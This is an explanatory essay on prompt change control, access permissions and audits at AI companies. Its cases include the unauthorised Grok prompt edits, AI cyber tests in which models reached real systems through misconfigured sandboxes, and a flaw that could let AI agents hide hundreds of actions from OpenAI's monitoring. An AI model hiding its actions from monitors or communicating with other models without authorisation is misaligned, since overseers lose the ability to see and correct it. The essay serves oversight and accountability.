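Suppose an engineer wants to rewrite the sentence about election questions in a system prompt. Under a full change-control process, she files a request with the old text, the new text, her reason, her test results and a plan for undoing the change. A colleague who didn't help write the new text reads both versions, tries some questions of his own, and approves or rejects the request. His approval has to cover the exact wording he read. If she can change the wording afterwards without a new approval, users may get a prompt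 that nobody reviewed.

Permission to deploy is separate from approval. The engineer's own account should not be able to write to the live system. Instead, she asks a deployment program to install the new prompt, and the program first checks for a valid approval. Ideally, it gives the prompt to one user in a hundred before releasing it to everyone. It also logs the prompt, the time, and the names of the engineer and reviewer where neither of them can edit the entry.

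Alerts are meant to catch problems that the reviewer missed or never got to see. Some alerts track the chatbot's answers, and would go off if replies about baseball suddenly mentioned an election. A simpler alert compares the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes. It uses few resources and catches an unapproved edit however the person made it. The person on call can then roll back to the previous version without waiting to find out what went wrong.

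Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it lacked several of these steps. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Staff then tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the losses worse. One case can't show how often such controls are worth the effort, but a second check of eight servers would have taken Knight very little work.

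### Least privilege, separation of duties and emergency access

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each person and program should have only the permissions they need for the job. Suppose 40 people can write to the live prompt, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of misusing that permission or losing their password to someone who does. The chance of at least one such event in a year is then 18%, compared with 2.5% if only five people have the permission.

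Least privilege usually fails because staff keep permissions they no longer need. An engineer gets access for a project and keeps it after moving to another team, because people complain about permissions they lack, not ones they no longer use. OpenAI's 2026 dismissals involved mailbox access that the company had not revoked. If permissions expire unless someone renews them, unused access ends by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a security drive begun in April 2026 reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, but it does not give the numbers before and after.

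Separation of duties means that no single person can propose, approve and deploy the same change. It fails when approval becomes automatic. Some companies let a request through if nobody objects within a day, or if its author labels it minor. It also fails when two engineers always approve each other's edits without reading them, even if the software still requires approval.

Administrators are harder to control because somebody has to maintain the deployment program, and that person can usually switch off the approval check or grant herself a missing permission. A company can require two administrators for any change to the approval settings and send the log to a system that a different team runs.

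Emergencies, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update, require a way to bypass the normal process. A well-designed emergency route lets one person act alone, but it alerts others immediately, expires within hours and requires a second person to review the edit the next day. If the reviewer rejects the edit, the company restores the old text. The route fails when staff use it for convenience. If they classify 15 of the 50 edits in a month as emergencies, anyone in a hurry can in practice skip the second approval.

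### The two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, now included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had thought the change would help and had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

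Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. But they caught it only after the edit went live, and no company can count on volunteers to read every edit. He did not say whether a written rule required the employee to ask first. If none did, the employee used poor judgment within the discretion xAI had left them. Unfamiliarity with the company's culture may explain why the employee wanted to make the edit, but not why the software let them make it.

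At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. That day, Grok kept answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies appeared to have stopped by Thursday, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change.

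In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces in full, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's internal policies and core values. It also acknowledged that someone had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. So xAI had a review process in May, at least, and the edit departed from it unless someone had granted an exception.

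xAI did not disclose how the person got round the review, and this matters for the remedy. If they used an old permission to write to the live prompt directly, xAI needed to revoke permissions. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, the reviewers needed more time or a stronger reason to look. If an administrator switched off the check, then extra reviewers would have made no difference.

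The company also withheld the text of the edit and the motive for it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that it did not reveal what happened to the staff involved. Press reports attributed the edit to an employee, but xAI's statement does not identify who made it. Grok told a user that "some rogue employee" was responsible, but this is not evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's internal affairs. The "white genocide" replies echoed claims that Musk had made publicly, and a journalist asked Grok whether he was the culprit, but no public evidence shows that he made the edit.

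Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that Grok's replies made nearly identical points whatever the question. She told the Associated Press that someone had probably written the response in by hand and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, testing the new prompt on a few unrelated questions would have revealed the fault before users saw it.

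### What became of xAI's promises

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a monitoring team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI began publishing its prompts immediately, but the published versions were not always complete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, called the process inadequate, and suggested updating the repository automatically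 whenever a new prompt went live.

Later that month xAI adjusted the prompts again and did publish the changes (Willison, 2025). In November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regularly releasing the full prompts used across its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their main systems.

The updates seem to have stopped at about that time. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated other repositories that month but had last updated the Grok prompts on 18 November 2025. xAI probably changed at least some of the prompts in those ten months, since the chatbot was in active development. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published its chat systems' prompts. He may have overlooked xAI's repository, or no longer counted it because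 it was out of date.

xAI seems to have kept its most visible promise imperfectly for about six months and then let it lapse. Outsiders cannot verify whether it kept the others. The company does not appear to have described the additional checks publicly. The July prompt may have passed review, in which case the reviewers judged badly, or it may have avoided review as the May edit did. xAI said in July that it was "actively monitoring" Grok, but that does not establish that the promised team existed or worked at night.

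### Unchecked assumptions in the tests of 2026

Test environments can also be misconfigured, and until 2026 AI companies controlled many of their settings less strictly than live products. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI security test. A letter to Anthropic from the American congressman Casar (2026) cites a later report in which OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication between models in late May but that nobody escalated its significance. Such a warning is of little use unless a named person receives it and knows when to stop the work.

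Other incidents came from tests run by Irregular, a security contractor founded in 2023 that builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. During some of these tests in 2026, models from all four companies reached real systems because the test environment had a live internet connection.

| Developer | How it learned | When it told the public | Explanation |
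|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, with a fourth case in September | Misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Misconfigured environment after a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September | Same issue as the others, according to Irregular |

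The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built was connected to the internet. Anthropic writes that neither company knew this until its review in July. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed because it left out some transcripts. The two companies had therefore relied on a false assumption for about six months.

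Irregular's engineers had considerable freedom in building the tests. They set the network controls, designed the scenarios and named the fictional companies that the models would attack. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they normally check that such a name does not belong to a real organisation. In one scenario they missed a little-known website with the same name, which Irregular attributes to human error. Because anybody can register a matching website after a test is built, the company now wants to repeat the check before each run.

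Anthropic's staff also affected the risk by telling the model that it was offline without verifying this, and by running it without the safeguards that block misuse in the public version. They usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which was very unlikely to reveal the problem. The three incidents in the first review involved six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. A technician could very probably have discovered the connection in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine.

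This closely resembles Snook's practical drift, in which each group relies on another to follow a procedure that the other has dropped. But the written specifications that Irregular and its clients exchanged are not public, so it is possible that they never had a shared procedure to drift from. Irregular points out that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. If only some tests are supposed to be online, a technician who sees that a test is online needs a record of what both companies agreed for that test to tell whether this is a mistake.

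### Dividing responsibility with a contractor

A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its supplier, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have checked the connections, watched the tests as they ran or read the logs more thoroughly, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

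Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If its clients set those deadlines to suit their launch dates, they share the blame for whatever Irregular didn't have time to do. But Irregular accepted the deadlines, and only its engineers could see the network settings directly. A developer that delegates a test is still responsible for it, and the four developers could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed. Apparently none of them got it, so the problem probably came from how the industry bought its tests as well as from one contractor's carelessness.

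Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was substantially one problem at one supplier and should be seen as a failure of supplier management. This is broadly right about the human decisions, but it understates how widely the error spread. She dates the incidents to May, while Anthropic's began in January and EconoTimes places Meta's in early July. Irregular likewise traces the issue to a single test scenario, although Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular may have meant only the case of the shared company name.

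When AI companies share a supplier, it can pass warnings between them as well as errors. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The public did not learn until September that Google was also affected. Irregular published its own account after its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. Outside experts were unimpressed by the account, and Zack Korman, who runs a security company, called it "full of excuses" in The Record. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still kept working with Irregular.

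Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He said Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this. Each contract should specify in advance who collects and reviews the logs. It could assign each duty to a named post at one company and require the other to confirm that the work was done. For example, Irregular could configure the network, and Anthropic could refuse to supply the model until its own staff had tested the connection.

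### The approvals that companies added

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and later resumed them under new conditions. It admitted that it had "largely" relied on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defence. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that the exercise can be solved, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor each run so that a violation alerts a person and ends the exercise. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

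These conditions directly address the assumption that failed, but Anthropic does not say which role signs off on the verification or which may allow a test to go online. A tester under pressure to finish in 48 hours could record the verification as done without opening a web page, unless somebody at Anthropic asks to see the result.

Irregular plans to work with its customers to document each test's setup, assumptions and parameters. It has also formed an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI has gone further and ruled out live internet access for training.

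Monitoring is still needed when someone has approved a risky configuration or wrongly believes it is safe. In separate tests of OpenAI's models, the British government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The total exposure was longer, because that hour excludes the time before detection, but the institute did not have to wait for a review of old transcripts.

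Switching off a model's safeguards for a test should require separate approval. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorised reduced safeguards during evaluations. Such settings can also persist outside tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. If this was unintended, a daily comparison of the live settings with the approved ones could have ended it within a day instead of eleven months. An approval with an expiry date would have required anyone who did intend it to justify it again.

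### Delay and routine sign-off

Controls take time and staff. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for roughly a month. Staff had been building them faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required every repaired environment to be certified again. During its security drive, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Earlier, smaller checks would probably have taken less time than the freeze, though Anthropic could not have known beforehand how many environments were faulty.

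The procurement experiment in Punjab suggests that a company shouldn't review everything with equal care. Suppose its engineers make 1,000 prompt edits a year, of which five are harmful. A careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of harmful edits, while a quick one takes two minutes and catches 20%. Reviewing every edit carefully takes about 333 hours and catches four harmful edits on average. Suppose also that 100 of the edits concern politics, medicine or safety, including four of the harmful ones. Reviewing those 100 carefully and the rest quickly catches 3.4 on average, or 85% as many, and takes about 63 hours, or about a fifth of the time.

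This saving depends on sorting the edits correctly. An engineer in a hurry will want to call her own edit routine, so the deployment program should do the sorting, for instance by sending any edit that names a politician to careful review. Sorting by subject can still miss edits that need careful review, because a sentence can have effects that its subject does not suggest.

Reviewers also get used to approving what they review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the environments in use. Such mistakes are easy to understand when most alarms are false. Irregular reports that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate moves in a test because the test consists of hacking. It also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.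 At that rate, a monitor that flagged only 2% of harmless runs would produce about 200 false alarms for every real one, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also test its reviewers by adding known bad edits to the queue and measuring how many they catch, because a high approval rate alone is little evidence of careful review. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans.

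### Controls that executives can avoid

A second reviewer can stop a colleague's change much more easily than a chief executive's. An owner who wanted a chatbot to repeat his political views could tell one employee to request the edit and another to approve it, and the log would record a change that followed every step. Separation of duties depends on the people who share the duties being able to refuse one another, but two employees with the same boss may not be able to refuse him.

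Companies can still make such an order harder to give quietly. Executives have no routine need to edit the live prompt, so under the principle of least privilege they should not have permission to do so. Companies can also require staff to record on the request form who wanted the change as well as who typed it, which would make a false answer itself a breach. They could also require a board committee to approve edits about the company's owners or their politics, although this offers no protection if the owner controls the board.

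Published prompts are a stronger check on an owner because readers outside the company don't work for him. Users found the February edit to Grok this way. But the owner can stop publishing, and outsiders who see an old prompt on GitHub can't easily tell whether the live one has changed. Willison's proposal for automatic publication would help, because anyone who wanted to keep a new prompt secret would have to change the deployment program, and that change would need a request, a second approval and a log entry.

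## Audits of whether staff followed the rules

Change control produces requests, approvals and log entries. In an audit, someone who did not make the changes reviews these records, usually months later, to check whether staff followed the rules.

Outsiders who examine AI companies have mostly tested their models rather than checked whether staff followed the rules. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of the model's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive people and attack computer systems, among other things. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they can't establish whether staff followed the company's rules when releasing it, since staff who skip a required test may still release a harmless model.

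Outsiders have also reviewed companies' arguments about risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read unredacted drafts, asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of key assumptions and interviewed employees. It agreed with the conclusion but thought some of the reasoning might be overconfident. METR (2026) was more critical of how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report dealt with AI research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic cited a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

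In both reviews, METR assessed whether the evidence supported a claim about risk, whereas an audit of conduct checks whether people followed a rule. The two overlap when a rule requires a convincing argument, because a weak argument then breaks the rule. METR also came close to auditing conduct in 2025, when it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.

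### The steps of an audit

To check whether engineers obeyed a rule that two people must approve every change to the live prompt, an auditor first needs the exact wording that applied on the date of each change. Companies amend their rules often enough to make this difficult. In September 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, a level of its safety standards, it would define the next level, ASL-4. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. It later added that the current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered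 detailed tests for spotting those capabilities early.

An auditor who applied the 2023 wording would record a departure, but one who applied the wording in force in May 2025 would probably record an amendment and might then ask whether Anthropic had announced it clearly. Anthropic had marked the change in a comparison document but had not explicitly mentioned it in its main version history.

Next, the auditor needs a complete list of decisions. If she starts from the file of approved requests, every edit on her list has an approval, so she cannot find the ones that lack it. She should start from the live system's version history and look for the approval behind each version. Only that search would find an edit like the one to Grok in May 2025, whose author bypassed xAI's review. A list can also be incomplete by accident, as Anthropic's was when its first search of test transcripts missed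 an incident.

If the list of edits is too long to check in full, the auditor draws a random sample. The engineers should not choose the edits or learn beforehand which ones she will examine.

For each edit in the sample, the auditor collects the request, the approval and the text that went live, and the time of each. If a reviewer approved a long prompt eight seconds after receiving it, the form is complete but he can't have read the prompt. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Written procedures help with the first question, but an auditor usually needs interviews, incident records or logs to answer the second. Gomez and colleagues cite audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

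She then compares the evidence with the criterion and writes her findings. She records an edit with one approval and no valid waiver as a departure. She should also report a running total of waivers, since even valid ones can accumulate, as they did at NASA. In the sample report from Gomez and colleagues, each finding has a risk rating, a recommendation, the managers' response and an owner.

The owner has to correct the cause. If an engineer edited the prompt through an old permission, reprimanding the engineer leaves the permission in place. The auditor should check a few months later whether the same route still works, since managers can easily mark a problem as fixed when they have only discussed it.

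### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share f of the recorded decisions are departures, and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being compliant, so all n are compliant with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that her sample contains at least one departure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. (This assumes that the sample is a small part of the list. If it is a large part, her chances are slightly better.)

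| Share of decisions that are departures | Sample of 50 | Sample of 150 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

If 2% of decisions depart from the rules, an auditor who checks a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one departure, and a sample of 150 raises that to 95%. If half of the departures left no record, perhaps because engineers edited the live system directly, only about 1% of the recorded decisions are departures, and her chance with a sample of 150 falls to about 78%. She would need to check about 300 decisions to get back to 95%. At 40 minutes per check, that adds 100 hours of work.

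Complete records are still worth more than those 100 hours. The larger sample restores her chance of finding something, but it cannot include unrecorded departures from the rules, and people who leave no record are more likely than others to have something to hide. If none of the departures were recorded, she could read every file and find nothing. A company with a limited budget should therefore pay for software that logs every change automatically before it pays for more auditors.

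A careless or dishonest auditor has much the same effect as missing records. If she looks at every departure in a sample of 150 but recognises or reports only half of them, the chance of a finding is again about 78%.

An audit that finds no departures from the rules also leaves some doubt. If 2% of decisions were departures, a sample of 150 would still contain none about 5% of the time. After a clean result, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 2%, but at a company with 1,000 prompt edits a year, that could still mean nearly 20 departures. That may be tolerable for routine edits. A company makes far fewer decisions to release a major model, and the auditor should examine all of them.

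She can also choose edits that she thinks are more likely to be departures. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 edits are departures, and that ten of these are among the 50 edits that engineers classified as emergencies. If she checks 20 of the emergency edits, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one departure, which is higher than if she checked 150 edits from the whole year. The pollution regulator in Gujarat likewise found more extreme polluters on visits it chose than on random ones. But she learns little about the other 950 edits this way, and engineers who know that she always checks emergencies can label their edits as something else, so she also needs some random checks.

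### Audits of road building in Indonesia

People who expect an audit may behave better before it happens. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally audited 4% of such projects. In about half of the villages, Olken raised the chance to 100%, and everyone running those projects knew this.

To measure how much money disappeared, engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into each road. Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official spending reports, according to a working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the gap fell from 27.7% of spending to 19.2%. Villages that were certain to be audited put more materials into their roads and reported the same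 prices as before. The savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

Even when everyone knew the auditors were coming, about 70% as much money went missing as otherwise. The auditors worked for the agency that normally monitored the programme. Many people considered that agency corrupt, so some officials may have expected to bribe the auditors or escape punishment. It is encouraging that auditors with this reputation had any effect.

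Olken also had villagers monitor the projects themselves, which had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Inviting more people to village meetings did almost nothing, and comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing the local officials. Similarly, when AI companies survey staff about broken rules, employees may answer more freely if the survey doesn't come from the manager whose team it concerns.

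The experiment supports the idea that officials steal less when an audit is certain, but it leaves open how much a company would gain by raising its audit rate from 4% to, say, 30%, because people may respond differently to a moderate risk of an audit. Engineers can also measure the gravel in a road. An auditor can similarly check whether a prompt edit had two approvals, but she has no such measure of whether staff tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous skills.

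### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked some of the measurements by repeating them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

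Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference probably came from their incentives rather than their characters.

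The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Random assignment alone might not make auditors honest. But the old arrangement had an obvious flaw, because an auditor who reported a violation risked losing next year's contract, and the customer could easily find a more lenient auditor.

AI companies could recreate this problem if they chose and paid their own auditors. Repeat checks are probably the easiest of Gujarat's remedies to copy. A board could hire a second auditor to re-examine 10% of the files that the first had cleared, without telling the first auditor in advance which files would be chosen.

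### A proposal for internal audit

Banks and listed companies commonly have an internal audit department, which examines the company's controls and reports to the board. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how a frontier AI developer might set one up. A chief audit executive would rank the company's risks, list the activities that control each risk, and propose a plan of audits, usually for the next twelve months, for the board to approve. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately, and Gomez and colleagues see internal audit as one way to do this.

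Audits would cover models, the systems around them and governance. Audits of models produce the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Audits of systems cover areas such as access permissions, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance cover who made a decision and whether they had the authority and information to make it. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies and risk registers but left known security flaws unpatched.

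Systems and governance matter most in an audit of whether staff followed the rules. An auditor can find out who approved a release, and whether that person had seen the test results, without running the model.

An in-house audit team knows the company well and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt that the team is impartial. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information and may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. They also want a cooling-off period before anyone who helped design a control can audit it.

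The Gujarat experiment suggests checking who sets the chief audit executive's pay and who can fire them. Reporting to the board offers little protection if the chief executive has either power, so the board should have both.

The proposal follows other industries in treating an annual audit as the baseline for high-risk areas. But Gomez and colleagues note that developers release major models about every 110 days, so roughly three releases would fall between annual audits. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas two to four times a year, with unscheduled reviews after incidents and automated checks where software can do them. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between major releases.

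More audits also take more time from the staff who answer questions and find documents. The sample plan sets aside 100 days for an audit of the company's cyber evaluations, another 100 for the classifiers that block harmful requests, and 80 for incident response. If those audits take up much of the safety team's time, the team may have less time to test models. Automatic checks on permissions and approvals would reduce this burden, which is another reason to keep good logs.

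Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four types: organisation charts and board minutes, written procedures, evidence of daily practice such as interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and model weights. Without evidence of daily practice, an auditor can assess only whether the rules are well designed. Access to weights creates the greatest security risk, but an auditor doesn't need them to check whether two people approved a change. A company could therefore give auditors who check staff conduct broad access to people and logs without exposing its most valuable secrets.

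If the company withholds necessary evidence, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance", which is weaker than the usual "reasonable assurance", and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. These recommendations draw on auditing standards and examples from other industries. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal at a frontier developer, so its costs there are uncertain.

### The outside assessors of 2026

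Anthropic and OpenAI both opened their offices to outside assessors in 2026. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, from 21 July to 11 August. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

In the summer pilot, one researcher each from METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their company devices never left the premises. The researchers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who sampled only the monitored actions would have missed any that an agent had hidden.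 OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside assessors. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

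| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer) | Monitoring of AI agents | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Requires Anthropic's approval |
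| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may challenge publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and limits on staff statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Own report, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |

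METR has six people at Anthropic, with offices and company hardware. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when a question of risk depends on it. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

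OpenAI's agreements are narrower. It can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant its requests.

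For anyone auditing conduct, the largest difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements is in access to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

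A list of interviewees pre-approved by the company is reasonable if the assessor only wants someone to explain how a training system works. It is much less suitable for checking whether staff skipped an approval, because the company would be choosing who gives evidence about its own conduct. Slack messages might reveal that a team had agreed to skip a step, which its official records probably would not.

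### Attestation, redaction and selection

OpenAI has some reason to insist on confirming what employees tell Apollo before Apollo publishes it, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and readers may take the remark as the company's position. But an assessor often first hears from an employee that staff departed from the rules. If the only other evidence is in files outside the agreed scope, OpenAI can keep Apollo from publishing the details by refusing to confirm the employee's account. Apollo may report the refusal, which at least alerts readers to a gap. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. What employees may say in such interviews also depends on the company's confidentiality rules and how it enforces them.

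Redaction raises a similar difficulty, because companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of training or safeguards that could help competitors and attackers. Reuters, in the report carried by CNA, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, but a source said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. An assessor who can publicly dispute redactions has some defence against their misuse. METR had no such right in the summer pilot, so readers of the published summary could not tell what was missing.

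In its 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. It found them justified on balance. An auditor checking whether staff followed the rules could apply the same criteria. The public has an interest in how many times engineers skipped an approval, but usually not in their names.

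Transluce must omit from its public report everything it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. This gives the committee some information that doesn't come from the executives it oversees. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to the committee.

In each of these arrangements, the company chose its assessor. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic requires assessors to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. These financial terms remove some of the motive that Gujarat's auditors had to please their customers.

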